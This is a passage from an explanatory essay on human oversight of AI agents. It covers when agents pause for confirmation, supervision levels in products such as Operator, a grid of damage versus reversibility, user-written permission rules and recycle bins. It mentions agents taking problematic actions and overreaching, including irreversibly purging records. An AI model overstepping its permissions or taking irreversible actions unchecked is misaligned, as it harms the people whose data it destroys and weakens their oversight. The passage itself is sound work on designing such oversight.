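Suppose the check takes ten minutes, 2% of plans contain such a flaw, and the check reveals half of those flaws. The check is then worthwhile only if the loss from a flaw would be equivalent to more than 1,000 minutes of work, or about 17 hours. Losing nine years of payroll records would easily exceed that. If the agent only moved the files and the manager could restore them in half an hour, the check would take ten minutes and save 0.3 minutes on average.

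Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a fuller model of when an agent should stop for confirmation during a long job. They had watched eight people supervise agents. These users usually checked the results, looked for the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Stopping after every step wastes the user's time, but if the agent stops only at the end, one early mistake can spoil all the later work. The model chooses stopping points to minimize the expected total time.

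In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. This is useful for jobs where a mistake wastes time. But the last stage of the pattern, redoing the work, is impossible once the agent has permanently deleted the only copy of a file, so a deletion needs a check beforehand even if the schedule puts the next stop later.

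Plan review doesn't remove the need for that later check. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents in a study of 48 people using them on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they could see them. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed. A question just before the purge would at least signal to the manager that this step was different from the others.

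Some products already vary the amount of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. It asks for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks altogether. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Comprehension checks would fit into such a scheme as an additional level:

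| Possible damage | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Rename a folder: no approval | Delete temporary files: ordinary approval |
| Large | Move the whole archive: ordinary approval | Purge old records: comprehension check |

A draft's size is a poor substitute for these two measures. By default, PR Quiz skips changes of fewer than 100 lines, which spares reviewers many trivial quizzes, but a one-line command can destroy the firm's records.

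Leaving users to decide in advance what needs approval may not work well either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote four rules for an agent before a simulated day of 18 actions. Among the first 94 participants analyzed, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than ordinary human approval. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But people apparently find it hard to foresee which actions will need their attention, and a firm would do better to require a check by default for any large, irreversible step.

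Developers can also reduce the number of steps that need such a check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), which is about programmers who don't understand their AI-written code, distinguishes measures that build understanding from safeguards that only limit the harm from lacking it. A recycle bin is such a safeguard. The manager could approve moving the old files into one for ninety days with an ordinary click, and answer the three questions only before the agent empties it. By then she would also know whether anyone had looked for a file.
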